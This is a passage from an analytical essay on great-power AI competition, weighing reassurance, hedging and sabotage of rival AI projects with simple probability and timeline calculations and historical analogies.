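Patell and Guest look more closely at how the United States could reassure a rival state that it would not use AI to destroy it. Like Delaney, they see that a promise might mean little once AI had made the United States so powerful. They add that an aggressive president might follow a peaceful one, or a peaceful one might become aggressive after gaining such power. The government's promises may also not cover AI companies, although Chinese military researchers have treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American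 state power.

But partial trust may be enough. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50 per cent chance that AI can give a country decisive power, a 50 per cent chance that the United States will get that power, and a 50 per cent chance that it would then use it against China. That makes p 0.125, just high enough to make sabotage worthwhile in the example. If the United States persuades them that the last chance is 40 per cent, p falls to 0.10 and sabotage is no longer worthwhile.

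The approaches can also conflict. Making data centres harder to attack undermines any reassurance that comes from their vulnerability, and sharing technology may help a rival attack. Modest progress on all three could still remove the incentive for sabotage. If q falls to 0.5, r rises to 0.04 and p falls to 0.16, sabotage is no longer worthwhile, though none of these changes would be enough alone.

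### Hedging and sabotage together

States do not have to choose between hedging and sabotage. Israel built missile defences and kept its own nuclear arsenal while it was bombing and sabotaging other countries' programmes. Sabotage can also buy time for a hedge. In the earlier sum for years of exposure, a delay of A years gives:

Years exposed = D + H − (B + A)

If the threatened state takes six months to notice the danger (D) and four years to build its hedge (H), while the leader needs two years to make its new capability usable (B), the threatened state is exposed for two and a half years. Delaying the leader by six months would cut this to two years. Closing the gap would take five such delays, and by then the leader would very likely know who was responsible.

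An attack that worked as well as the Americans hoped in 1964 would close the gap at once. But it would probably have to be large and obvious, which would make retaliation more likely. It might also lead the victim to move its work underground and spend more on it, as Iraq did after Osirak. In that case, the attacker would gain time at first but later face a bigger project that it knew less about.

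Sabotage can interfere with other hedges. A country that hopes to keep up by stealing its rival's models needs the rival to keep building them, and an attack may expose the spies or software it uses to steal them. A laggard with good access to the leader's work would therefore be wise to copy it quietly for as long as possible.

Sabotaging a nuclear power's AI project is most dangerous in a crisis. The government responsible may expect retaliation and disperse its missiles as a precaution. If the victim's data centres had failed that same week, its leaders would be even more likely to mistake the dispersal for preparations to attack.
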